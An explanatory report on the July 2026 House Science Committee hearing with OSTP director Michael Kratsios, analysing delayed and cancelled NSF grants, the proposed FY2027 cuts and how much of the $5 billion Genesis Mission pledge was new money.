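# The July 22, 2026 House hearing on research cuts and the $5 billion Genesis Mission pledge

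## What was the hearing of July 22, 2026, and who took part?

On July 22, 2026, the US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee questioned Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, about cuts and delays in federal research funding. About an hour earlier, the White House had announced more than $5 billion in commitments to the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in science. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Kratsios what had happened to nearly $1 billion that she said the administration was clawing back from divisions of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at US universities. She also asked whether any of the $5 billion came from NSF's money. "I'm not familiar with those details, I would refer you to NSF," he answered, according to an August 6 letter to him from House Science Committee Democrats (2026).

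### Kratsios and his office

Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), not NSF. Congress set up OSTP in 1976 to give the president scientific advice. According to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing paper (or "charter") for the hearing, the administration wanted $7.965 million and 33 posts for OSTP in 2027, the same as the year before. NSF had $8.75 billion in 2026, roughly 1,100 times as much.

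NSF has been an independent agency since Congress founded it in 1950, and by law it has its own director and governing board. It had neither a confirmed director nor a board in July 2026, when Kratsios referred Lofgren to it. The last director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, left in April 2025, according to FedScoop's report on the hearing, *OSTP’s Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions*. Trump dismissed all 22 sitting board members on April 25, 2026. Brian Stone, NSF's chief of staff, was doing the director's job.

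OSTP influences the science agencies by coordinating them through an interagency council and helping to shape their budgets before Congress sees them. In a joint memorandum published the week of the hearing, Kratsios and Russ Vought, the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told science agencies to build the administration's priorities into their next budget requests, as the American Institute of Physics reported in *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). At the hearing, Kratsios said that OSTP makes sure agencies pursue the president's priorities, but that the White House does not pick which proposals NSF funds. Several Democrats doubted his claim about NSF proposals.

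He is director of OSTP, an office Congress created, and the Senate had to confirm him, which it did on March 25, 2025. He is also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, a post that needed no confirmation and lets him advise Trump in confidence. Some earlier presidents also gave both posts to one person.

In Trump's first term he was US chief technology officer and later also acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering. According to the New York Times reporters Flavelle and Stolberg in *Trump’s plan for science*, he had previously worked at an investment fund run by the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, and he has a bachelor's degree in politics from Princeton, whereas previous science advisers held doctorates.

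### The committee

Under Rule X of the House, the Science Committee reviews the government's nonmilitary research "on a continuing basis". NSF falls within its jurisdiction, as Lofgren (2026) had reminded Stone in a June letter. Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, chaired the committee at the time of the hearing. Lofgren, a California Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, had been the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, since 2023.

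The Democrats conceded in their August letter that, as the minority, they could not compel Kratsios to testify and could only ask him for a briefing. Democrats then won the House in the November midterms, and Lofgren was in line to chair the committee, as reported in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026).

The committee's main legislative power is to *authorise*, which means writing the bills that create research programmes, set their rules and limit how much Congress may spend on them. A separate committee, Appropriations, drafts the bills that supply the money. The two amounts can differ widely. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress authorised $18.9 billion for NSF in 2027. In May 2026, House appropriators proposed $7 billion for that year, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science*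 (2026).

At the hearing, Jay Obernolte, a Republican member, asked Kratsios whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, had enough money to do its job. Kratsios said it could use more, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science*. The Science Committee had approved a bill to authorise the centre in June, but it did not have the power to fund it.

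### How research money reaches a laboratory

The hearing can be confusing because its official subject was the president's proposal for fiscal year (FY) 2027, while much of the Democrats' questioning concerned FY2026, which had ten weeks left. A federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so FY2026 ended on September 30, 2026.

Suppose that a biologist applies to NSF for a $500,000 grant. The money has to get through three stages.

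1. **Request.** OMB prepares the president's yearly budget proposal, which has no force until Congress acts. For FY2027 Trump asked for about $4.0 billion for NSF, 55% less than it had in FY2026. The biologist may worry about that number, but it neither gives nor takes away a dollar.
2. **Appropriation.** Congress passes a law that provides money for a stated purpose. It did this for FY2026 in January 2026, more than three months into the year, and gave NSF $8.75 billion despite the administration's push for deep cuts. NSF now has money that it can spend on biology. The biologist still has none.
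3. **Obligation.** Outside experts assess the application, NSF staff recommend it, and the agency makes the award. At that point NSF has legally bound itself to pay the $500,000, and the laboratory can start hiring.

The dispute on July 22 was largely about how agencies obligate the money Congress appropriates. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on OSTP's FY2027 Research Priorities*, Lofgren (2026) complained that Congress had funded NSF but "money is not getting out the door". Babin took nearly the opposite view in his opening statement, saying that Washington had for years "measured success by dollars obligated rather than by results achieved" and crediting the administration with changing that. Both can be right about the facts. An agency that obligates slowly might be choosing more carefully or withholding money that Congress told it to spend, and the totals alone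 do not show which.

Any FY2026 money in NSF's main research account that the agency has not obligated by September 30 remains available for another year, because the account's funds last two years. But a grant that arrives a year late may keep the biologist from hiring a graduate student.

### The Genesis Mission before July

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. He directed the Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the national laboratories, to build the American Science and Security Platform, a system that links the government's supercomputers, experimental facilities, scientific datasets and AI models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as "closed-loop", meaning roughly that AI helps plan experiments and learns from their results. The stated goal was to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Darío Gil, a DOE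 under secretary, became the mission's director, and OSTP was to coordinate the other agencies. Kratsios later told the committee that one reason for the launch was the large stock of scientific data at the national laboratories, which researchers could use to train AI. The mission had no defined budget when Trump announced it, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, although Congress had given DOE $150 million in July 2025 to prepare scientific data for AI. DOE signed agreements with 24 companies, universities and philanthropies in December. In February 2026 it published 26 "challenges", research problems in energy, basic science and national security. Genesis was still mostly a DOE programme in March, when the department invited scientists to apply for funding to work on these challenges.

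### July 21 and 22

On the evening of Tuesday, July 21, OSTP released *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report of more than 120 pages in which Kratsios argues for changing how the government funds research. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive rethinking of the system since 1945, when Vannevar Bush, Franklin Roosevelt's science adviser, wrote the report that the postwar system is based on. By the Democrats' count, the new report came out sixteen hours before Kratsios was due to testify, and nobody formally notified the committee.

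The Genesis Mission summit opened the next morning at the Capital Hilton. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Summit Agenda* (2026) lists Kratsios and Energy Secretary Chris Wright as the opening speakers, from 9:00 to 9:25. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) announced that more than 15 agencies would now contribute to Genesis, with "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments". MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the announcement came nearly an hour before Kratsios appeared before the committee. The hearing was due to start at 10:15 in the Rayburn House Office Building, while the summit's panel of agency leaders was still under way across town.

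So the members had the report for one night and the pledge for about an hour. Towards the end of the hearing, April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and other members complained that they had had no chance to review the report and prepare questions, according to Kuo (2026) in *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop*, a column for a federation of biology societies. The complaint seems fair, since Kratsios built his testimony around the report and invited the committee to turn its recommendations into law, which is hard to discuss without having read them.

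The members had even less information about the pledge. In his written testimony, Kratsios (2026) gave the total and named the agencies joining DOE, with NSF listed first, but gave no amount for any of them. Scientific American also reported that he told the committee the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. That makes his answer to Lofgren harder to interpret. He evidently knew that NSF was taking part but said he did not know which NSF money was involved.

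Most of the other questions followed party lines. Among the Democrats:

- George Whitesides of California pressed Kratsios on the slow pace of NSF grants and on whether OSTP had a hand in approving them.
- Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon also asked about White House involvement in NSF's reviews.
- Deborah Ross of North Carolina attacked a proposed OMB rule that would let political appointees block grants.
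- Bill Foster worried that a small, insular group was steering AI policy.

On the Republican side, Babin asked how changes to the grant rules would restore accountability, and Mike Haridopolos of Florida praised the administration's funding for NASA. Rich McCormick asked about the biotechnology workforce, and Matt Van Epps of Tennessee asked about Chinese AI models. Members of both parties brought up the effect of data centres on water and electricity prices, the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA) reported in *House and Senate Committees Hold Hearings on the State of American Science*.

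### What record exists

COSSA links to a video recording of the hearing. No official printed transcript appears to be public. The House Science Committee Democrats' hearing page lists the witness and Lofgren's opening statement but includes nothing from the questioning.

The prepared texts by Kratsios, Babin and Lofgren are official, but speakers depart from their texts. In an unimportant difference, Lofgren's prepared statement accuses the administration of "systematically destroying U.S. science", while Flavelle and Stolberg quote her as saying "the U.S. science enterprise".

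This report takes its quotations from the questioning from press reports, the Democrats' letter of August 6, and a partial transcript in the Office of Rep. Van Epps' *Rep. Van Epps Speaks at SST Budget Hearing* (2026), which covers only Van Epps' exchange with Kratsios. The letter has the longest verbatim passages on NSF, but it is partisan. Lofgren and Whitesides wrote and signed it to accuse Kratsios of apparently misleading them, and it reproduces only their own exchanges with him.

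Other accounts support the letter on Kratsios's most important answer. COSSA quotes him in the same words, "not familiar with those details", and FedScoop paraphrases him to the same effect. The accounts differ on what he said next. According to the House Science Committee Democrats, he said that the nation should be "more deliberative and specific" about tackling grand challenges, a remark about large national projects. Scientific American reports him saying that NSF must be "more deliberative" about what research it funds, which is a criticism of how the agency awards grants. He may have said both, but the written accounts do not establish whether he did.

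## What was in the $5 billion Genesis Mission pledge?

No public document appears to show how the White House arrived at $5 billion. Agencies' announcements account for about $3.7 billion, and much of that was either money for research the agencies were already funding or money Congress had not yet provided.

Kratsios (2026), in *Statement before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*, addressed the total in only one sentence, writing that eight other federal bodies were joining DOE's "ongoing efforts" and "mobilizing more than $5 billion in total commitments". The eight were NSF, NASA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the departments of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War), Health and Human Services, Agriculture, Homeland Security and Transportation. He did not say how many years the $5 billion covered, or whether it included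 money that DOE had already awarded.

The White House release was much longer but hardly more specific about money. According to the release, more than 15 agencies would contribute "research awards, funding opportunities, specialized scientific datasets, and research facilities". An award pays for research, whereas a funding opportunity is an invitation to apply, and sharing a dataset may cost very little. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, was to provide health records and genetic data from its Million Veteran Program. It is unclear whether anyone put a dollar value on these records and data.

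The White House gave no amount for any agency. Unlike an appropriation or an obligation, a "commitment" is not a legal category of federal spending.

### The amounts that agencies made public

Several agencies gave their own figures on July 22. The Defense Department gave the largest, saying it was "on track" to commit over $200 million in FY2026 and over $1.3 billion in FY2027, AIP reported. At the summit, Darío Gil, the mission's director, announced over $250 million for DOE's first research awards. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, estimated that his agency would contribute more than $100 million over the next few years.

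Brian Stone, NSF's acting head, listed $400 million for automated laboratories, over $80 million for data infrastructure and up to $100 million for datasets that researchers can use with AI (Stone, in *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*). Elsewhere, NSF put the data infrastructure awards at $83 million.

Two more amounts come from agencies' own releases. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the medical research agency within Health and Human Services, gives one in *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026). The Department of the Interior gives the other in *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission* (2026). Kratsios did not mention Interior when he listed the bodies for the committee, but the White House included it in its release.

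| Agency | What the money is for | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Genesis challenges | over $200 million | FY2026 | AIP |
| Defense | Genesis challenges | over $1.3 billion | FY2027 | AIP |
| DOE | First research awards | over $250 million | nine months for most, three years for the largest | AIP |
| NSF | 20 automated laboratories | $400 million | four years | Stone |
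| NSF | Data infrastructure | $83 million | not given | NSF |
| NSF | AI-ready datasets | up to $100 million | proposals due November 2026 | Stone |
| NASA | Not specified | over $100 million | "next few years" | AIP |
| NIH | Research in six challenge areas | over $1.2 billion | FY2026 and FY2027 | NIH |
| Interior | Data and research | about $110 million | FY2025 and FY2026 | Department of the Interior |

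The Defense, DOE, NSF and NASA items add up to about $2.4 billion ($1,500 million + $250 million + $583 million + $100 million = $2,433 million). Including the NIH item brings the total to about $3.6 billion, and including Interior's as well brings it to about $3.7 billion.

The other agencies do little to close the gap:

- Agriculture planned to launch a challenge on crop genetics later in 2026, but USDA (2026) attached no amount to it.
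- Transportation announced an initiative on roads, bridges and other infrastructure, also without an amount, in the Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches New Initiative Using AI to Modernize Transportation Infrastructure* (2026).
- NIST signed its agreement with DOE two weeks after the hearing. Its contribution runs through two AI centres that it operates with the nonprofit MITRE. NIST had already announced those centres as a $20 million project, according to CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity*.

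That leaves about $1.3 billion unexplained. The $320 million DOE had awarded in earlier Genesis grants may account for part of it. Interior also mentioned about $405 million that "remains actively supporting" its ongoing research and data collection, but didn't make clear whether this counted towards the pledge. Including both amounts would bring the total to only about $4.5 billion.

Another candidate is the $1.2 billion that the administration had requested for a new DOE office to run Genesis, listed in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. That amount is close to the size of the gap. If the White House counted it, the pledge included money that had only been requested. But this is a guess based only on the similar amounts.

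The sum is only a rough guide because it combines amounts that cover different periods. Defense's $1.3 billion is for one year, while NSF's $400 million covers four years, or about $100 million a year if NSF spreads it evenly. NASA's figure is an estimate with no end date. Some amounts are minimums ("over") and one is a maximum ("up to").

Agencies may also have counted the same work twice. The Defense Department's best-described project is the Digital Biosecurity Forge, a supercomputing facility it is developing with DOE's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The total is too high if each department counted the whole project rather than just its own share.

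### Was the money new?

It was unclear whether the $5 billion was new funding, although headlines made it sound that way. Two days after the announcement, UIDP's *3-Minute Read* (2026), a briefing for a network of universities and companies, warned that it was "not yet clear where the funding will come from". By UIDP's account, Congress had appropriated only an original $300 million for Genesis, and key congressional staff worried that agencies might take the rest from programmes Congress had already funded. The Association of American Universities also found the source of the money unclear (Agarwal, in *Many AAU Institutions Among DOE’s First Genesis Awards for AI Driven Science*).

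Congress had already appropriated some of the pledged money, though mostly not for Genesis by name. This includes the Defense Department's $200 million for FY2026, DOE's first awards, and whatever part of the $1.2 billion NIH had already obligated. NIH did not say how large that part was.

DOE's case is the best documented. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined the department's two main rounds of Genesis funding: the $320 million in earlier awards for the computing platform and the $294 million on offer to research teams. According to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, most of this money came from DOE's regular annual appropriations, including money for work its Office of Science was already funding, and from the national laboratories' own research funds. Some came from the 2025 budget law, which provided $115 million for DOE's nuclear weapons agency and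 the $150 million for AI in civilian science. So a physicist who wins a Genesis grant may be getting money that the Office of Science would otherwise have given to another physicist.

A larger part depended on Congress, which had not passed the FY2027 spending bills when Kratsios testified. Defense's $1.3 billion for FY2027 makes up more than a third of the $3.7 billion that can be traced, and NIH's "planned" FY2027 spending adds to that. Defense could not yet obligate any of its FY2027 money, though agencies routinely plan ahead and there is nothing improper about Defense saying how it intends to use next year's budget.

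NSF's *Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery (AI Datasets)* (2026) set a November 4, 2026 deadline for proposals to the agency's dataset programme, so the awards will come in FY2027 at the earliest. NSF might still pay for some of them with leftover FY2026 money.

The pledge also includes relabelled work, which agencies were already doing. Interior is the clearest example. Its $110 million includes spending from FY2025, which ended almost eight weeks before Trump created the Genesis Mission. Much of what Interior described, such as geological mapping and drought forecasting, is also its ordinary work, though the data may well be useful for training AI models.

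NIH was fairly open about what its $1.2 billion covered. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that the agency "has been actively investing" in these areas and that the money was "aligned" with them. He promised new funding opportunities alongside that sum. According to MyChesCo's *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative*, the Defense Department was likewise aligning research money across its biomanufacturing, health and biosecurity programmes with Genesis. The only project with a stated budget, the Digital Biosecurity Forge, was due to receive $30 million in FY2026 and $150 million in FY2027, together 12% of Defense's $1.5 billion.

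NSF's automated laboratories are harder to classify. Robots in these laboratories run experiments that researchers program remotely, and AI helps plan the work and analyse the results. NSF invited proposals on July 16, 2025, with a deadline of November 20, four days before Trump's executive order (NSF's *Test Bed* (2025)). At the time of the invitation, it expected to make up to six awards and spend up to $100 million, if Congress provided the money. A year later it announced 20 awards.

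The programme therefore did not originate with Genesis, but it had grown to nearly four times its planned size. NSF did not say in its announcement where the additional $280 million came from, which bears on Lofgren's question about NSF money in the pledge. The $400 million figure also slightly overstates the federal contribution. NSF is providing $380 million, and the other $20 million or so comes from the Astera Institute, a philanthropy.

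Similarly, NSF opened the competition for the $83 million in data infrastructure funding in August 2025 (NSF's *Integrated Data Systems & Services (IDSS)* (2025)). NSF also asked scientists to send Genesis-related proposals to its existing programmes (NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter*). That request adds no money, but it could make relabelling easier in future because an ordinary NSF grant can now count as support for Genesis.

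The pledge had some substance. NSF opened its dataset competition the day before the announcement, the laboratory programme grew a lot, and Defense planned to spend over six times as much in FY2027 as in FY2026. Clearly not all of the $5 billion was new, but we can't say how much was without knowing what agencies would have spent otherwise.

Whether relabelling matters depends on what happens to the rest of the research budget. In an April interview for *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026), Asad Ramzanali, OSTP's chief of staff under President Biden, welcomed DOE's roughly $300 million for research teams but worried that it came alongside a proposed 55% cut to NSF. In his view, Genesis should be one part of a larger federal portfolio and cannot replace what NSF does.

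### The 278 first-round projects

DOE announced its first 278 Genesis research projects on the same day as the pledge, and some reports treated the two announcements as one. Skinner (2026), writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, described "278 awards sharing up to $5 billion". The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* also presented the $5 billion as funding the 278 projects.

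This is wrong by a factor of more than 15. In March, DOE had offered $293 million for teams working on its challenges, and the 278 projects came from that competition. If they shared $5 billion, they would get an average of $18 million each. All but one will receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months of work, according to a report in Science that Agarwal quotes. Those 277 awards would cost $139 million to $208 million, and the remaining award, for $60 million, brings the total to between $199 million and $268 million. That range is consistent with the "over $250 million" that Gil announced.

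DOE chose the 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (Dahlkamp, *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*, 2026), so roughly one in 18 succeeded. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The projects involve 342 institutions (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). The teams also get access to DOE's supercomputers and to AI models from its industry partners.

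The three-year, $60 million project, called Prometheus, is part of a challenge on nuclear energy. Idaho National Laboratory leads the project, which aims to use AI to halve both the time it takes to develop a reactor and the cost of running one (Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026)).

The smaller projects are more varied. A Northwestern University team will search for materials that can separate lithium isotopes, which matters for fusion energy. University of Utah researchers will combine cloud-chamber observations with AI and computer models to study how clouds produce rain. A Carnegie Mellon group wants automated laboratories with different equipment to be able to work together.

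The grants for 278 teams were the most concrete part of the $5 billion list of commitments, but none was guaranteed on July 22. DOE had selected the teams for negotiations, which it described in its announcement as "not a commitment by DOE to issue an award or provide funding". It could still withdraw a selection for any reason.

DOE later selected another 12 large projects and six small ones. It put the first-year total at 297, one more than the sum of the two rounds (Department of Energy).

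### What companies and other partners offered

DOE separately announced more than $800 million from companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. This money is not part of the $5 billion, which the White House described as "Federal commitments". Adding it to the agencies' figures would understate the gap in the federal total.

The partners contribute through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which in July included 41 outside organisations as well as DOE's laboratories and weapons sites. According to the Department of Energy (2026), the $800 million covers computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services, scientific expertise, research partnerships and some direct funding. DOE did not say how much of this was cash. Google's share was $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models.

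Credits can be very useful to a laboratory that needs computing time, but they cannot be used to pay a graduate student's salary. They may also cost the company less than their stated value, which depends on the prices it sets for its own services. IFP notes that members also benefit from access to DOE's data, expertise and infrastructure.

Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that by late November the consortium had grown to about 70 organisations and industry's commitments had grown to $2.5 billion. These commitments were also largely in computing power, access to models and tokens.

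### Gil's request for more money

DOE's award structure creates a need for more funding. A team that does well in its first nine months can apply for a second award of $6 million to $15 million. If only one in ten of the 277 smaller projects received a second award, DOE would need roughly $170 million to $420 million.

The administration had hoped to fund Genesis partly through the new $1.2 billion DOE office, which had no budget in FY2026. The administration proposed to take the $1.2 billion from the Office of Science, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, so most of it would not have been extra money for science. Together, the two offices would have received $8.34 billion, only about $90 million more than the Office of Science had in FY2026. House appropriators instead gave the Office of Science $8.53 billion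 and the new office nothing.

IFP had warned DOE that a long list of goals would make the mission harder to explain to Congress. It recommended that DOE choose fewer than the 26 challenges it had published in February and measure progress on each. The administration instead expanded the list to 33 in July, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

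By November 23, both chambers had rejected the $1.2 billion request, according to Wilkinson. Senate appropriators had proposed capping Genesis work across three existing DOE offices at about $467.8 million, but Congress had not passed a final bill. A stopgap law held DOE to FY2026 funding levels until December 11.

Gil had already said in April the mission would need more from Congress. Four months after the $5 billion announcement, he told Wilkinson the mission was still "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". He called Genesis a decade-long project that could not reach the scale he wanted "without Congress making it their own".

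## Which research cuts were lawmakers asking about?

Democrats were mostly asking about money that Congress had already given NSF for FY2026 and that NSF was slow to award. But "cuts" could also mean the much smaller budget Trump wanted for FY2027, or the grants NSF had cancelled since the spring of 2025. Congress may never enact a proposed cut, but a cancelled grant takes away money a scientist was already spending, and a slow award leaves a scientist waiting for money that may never come.

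### The budget Trump proposed for FY2027

Trump asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 54.7%, from $8.75 billion to $3.963 billion, according to the House Science Committee's charter for the hearing. The charter separately counts the $900 million he requested for an Antarctic research ship. NSF estimated that the share of proposals it funds would fall from 18% to 7%. In 2021, when that share was higher, NSF's director testified that the agency was funding only half of the good work it could have funded if it had the money.

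Zhang (2026) reported in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* that NSF would make 2,900 competitive awards in FY2027 under the request, down from 7,400 in FY2025. The average research grant would be 14% larger. Engineering would lose 75% of its 2025 funding and biology 72%, and NSF would close its social science directorate. AI would lose 32% and quantum science 37%, although NSF had named both as areas of the highest strategic importance.

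The cut to NIST is almost as large, at 53.8% (from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million), but two thirds of it comes from the end of one-time projects that Congress funded in the FY2026 law. Those projects accounted for $405.3 million in NIST's main research account and $257.9 million in its construction account. Without them, NIST's budget would fall 28%, from $1,183.9 million to $853.9 million. More than half of that 28% cut comes from ending a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers improve their production. Funding for NIST's AI work would grow by $17 million, nearly all of it for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the body Obernolte asked about.

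In May, House appropriators proposed about $1 billion for NIST. Hill Heat describes this as a $160 million cut from 2026, which is correct only if one-time projects are excluded.

Congress had rejected nearly the same NSF cut a year earlier, when Trump requested $3.9 billion for FY2026. That request would have cut about $5 billion from NSF's FY2025 budget of $9.06 billion, though Lofgren's prepared statement called it a $3 billion cut. For FY2027, House appropriators again proposed more than Trump requested, but their $7 billion would still be a 20% cut.

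NSF plans around the president's request before Congress acts. In August 2026 it invited proposals for FY2027 and said it expected to make over 30% fewer grants in astronomy, chemistry, materials science and mathematics, depending on what Congress provided. It also planned to award only 1,500 graduate fellowships. Susan Brennan, who used to help run the fellowship programme, told AIP's FYI that NSF basically has to go by the president's budget at this stage. Those plans can change a lot. For FY2026 Trump requested enough money for about 800 fellowships, but NSF awarded nearly 2,600.

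### Grants that NSF had already cancelled

NSF cancelled over a thousand grants in April 2025 and another 344 in early May. It told NPR that the 344 "were not aligned with agency priorities" (Michigan Public, 2025). The New York Times soon counted more than 1,600 cancelled grants worth about $1.5 billion, mainly in science education and diversity programmes, according to EHN's *NSF grant funding falls by half as Trump administration slashes science budgets*.

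Grant Witness, a nonprofit that tracks disruptions to federal research grants, gives a lower figure. Its *NSF grant data update* (2026) put the unspent money on NSF grants that were still cancelled in June 2026 at $762 million. The $1.5 billion seems to be the full value of the grants, including money that laboratories had already spent. Grant Witness counts only what remained when NSF first interrupted each grant, and leaves out grants that NSF has since reinstated. It also noted that a new round of cancellations was under way.

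Lofgren complained at the hearing about agencies "canceling grants mid-way". The longest exchange about NSF's pace, though, was about new grants.

### Whitesides's two charts

Whitesides held up two posters based on data from Grant Witness. One showed that NSF had awarded 55% fewer grants than at the same point in 2024, Kuo reported. The other showed that NSF had obligated 30% less money, the lowest amount in six years.

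Whitesides argued that early-career applicants in smaller laboratories lose out when NSF concentrates its money in fewer, bigger grants. Kratsios had said in his opening statement that he wanted to prioritise young American scientists, so Whitesides asked him what was going on.

Kratsios referred Whitesides to NSF, as he had Lofgren, but this time he also said he would look into it and report back. When Whitesides pressed him, Kratsios said the administration was making sure that NSF's selections were in line with the president's budget, and that "the pace and the speed at which we do that has to be responsible". He did not dispute the charts. He said "nothing would make me happier" than getting closer to previous years, and promised to do everything he could "to help move that line" (FedScoop).

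If he meant his explanation literally, it is hard to see why NSF should match its grants to the president's FY2026 budget, since Congress had turned down that $3.9 billion request. He may just have meant the president's priorities, which is how Kuo and FedScoop both understood him. Even then, checking grants against those priorities explains why NSF might be slow, but not why it would end the year with fewer grants. Whitesides also questioned who was doing the checking, since NSF had no political appointees of its own.

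### How the charts compare with other counts

Shortly before the hearing, the Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents large research universities, published figures on NSF grants. *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that NSF had made 2,179 grants in FY2026 by July 5, down 42% from 3,744 by the same point in FY2025 and 63% from the FY2021 to FY2024 average of 5,865. NSF had obligated $2.2 billion, down 19% from $2.7 billion the year before and 35% from the average of $3.4 billion.

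Whitesides's figures of 55% and 30% are a little smaller than the gaps with the four-year average. That seems about right, because he compared NSF with 2024 alone and spoke more than two weeks later, when NSF was catching up. But AAU's figures also come from Grant Witness, as do most of the counts in the press, so they don't independently confirm his.

| Date in 2026 | Grants so far in FY2026 | Same point in FY2025 | Same point in FY2021–24 | Named source |
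|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | 613 | not given | about five times as many | APS News |
| July 5 | 2,179 | 3,744 | 5,865 on average | Agarwal |
| August 19 | 5,684 | not given | not given | 文 |
| September 17 | 6,200 | 8,600 | over 10,000 each year | Quinn |

The April count comes from *Science Policy News from AIP* (APS News, 2026). The August count comes from *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Nature report. The September count comes from *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026).

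NSF made about 3,500 grants between July 5 and August 19, more than in the previous nine months combined. NSF staff had to submit all their new proposals for the year by August 3, which may explain some of the rush. Summer is also always busy, and even in FY2025 NSF made more than half its grants after early July. A chart drawn in July can therefore show delay, but it tends to exaggerate how far NSF will fall short at the end of the year.

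Grant Witness overestimated the shortfall in NSF awards. In June, *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (Ross, 2026) compared NSF's pace with 1973, when it made only about 1,700 awards. Ross allowed for a late surge but thought it would have to be unprecedented. NSF passed 1,700 awards by early July and ended up with more than three times that number. The total is still very low, but it is closer to the levels of the early 1980s than to that of 1973.

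The House Science Committee Democrats also seem to have used an old number. Citing a June 30 Grant Witness post, they wrote in their August 6 letter that NSF was 30–40% behind the previous year "on getting money out the door". The gap in money was 19% in early July by AAU's figures and 22% in mid-September by Quinn's. The letter's range would have been more accurate for the number of grants.

Committee Republicans, by contrast, understated the cuts. At a hearing in June, they said that NSF's total funding for the year was "very commensurate" with the past, according to Zhang (2026) in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*. NSF officials also told universities privately that the agency had almost caught up with its FY2025 spending. Grant Witness's data do not support that claim for July, and in September NSF was still $1.8 billion behind.

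### How Grant Witness counts, and what it misses

NSF publishes a record of each award, and the government website USAspending lists what agencies obligate. Grant Witness combines the two and adds up the awards and dollars by day of the fiscal year, according to its *Methods for Funding Curves*. Grant Witness removes grants that moved with a scientist to a new university, which would otherwise count twice.

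Grant Witness plots each grant on its curve by the project's start date, so a grant that NSF awards in June for work beginning in August may appear late. This matters less when comparing years, as long as NSF leaves the usual gap between an award and its start date.

Obligations are harder to date. One of Grant Witness's sources lists them only by fiscal year, so Grant Witness had assumed that NSF obligated the money when it last updated the grant. This created a false spike in April 2026, which included money that the National Center for Atmospheric Research had received in December. A Nature reporter noticed the problem, and *Updates to NSF Funding Curves* (Ross, 2026) describes the correction, which moved money between months and avoided some double counting.

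Sources disagree on the number of NSF awards even for FY2025, which has ended. NSF's website lists 8,377 competitive awards from 43,532 proposals, while its budget request lists 7,400. Ross counts about 8,650 new awards, which may include some renewals and transfers he could not filter out. Differences of several hundred grants between sources therefore don't mean much, but the FY2026 shortfall is several thousand.

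A count of grants also gives a $50,000 conference grant the same weight as a $20 million research centre. The dollar totals avoid that problem, but they mix money for new grants with payments on old ones.

### Why NSF could make fewer grants without spending less

NSF used to pay many of its grants in yearly instalments. In FY2026 staff said they could no longer do this in most cases, according to 文's summary of the Nature report. NSF instead paid new grants in full at the start and paid off the remaining instalments on older ones.

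If the biologist's $500,000 grant lasts five years and NSF pays it in instalments, NSF needs $100,000 from this year's budget. If NSF pays it all at once, the biologist gets the same grant, but other applicants have $400,000 less available to them this year. NSF should be able to make more grants again after a few years, when it has few old instalments left to pay. Until then, it can spend its whole budget and still make many fewer grants.

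Something similar happened in FY2025. Ross found that NSF spent its full $8.2 billion for grants, but the budgets of its newly awarded projects totaled only about $6 billion, over 25% less than the year before. NIH also obligated all its money in both FY2025 and FY2026 while making fewer awards, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) from AAMC, the association of US medical schools.

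In FY2026, however, NSF also fell behind in dollars, so paying up front cannot fully explain the drop in new grants. Nature attributed most of the drop to $1 billion that NSF had moved into a central account that its ordinary programmes could not draw on.

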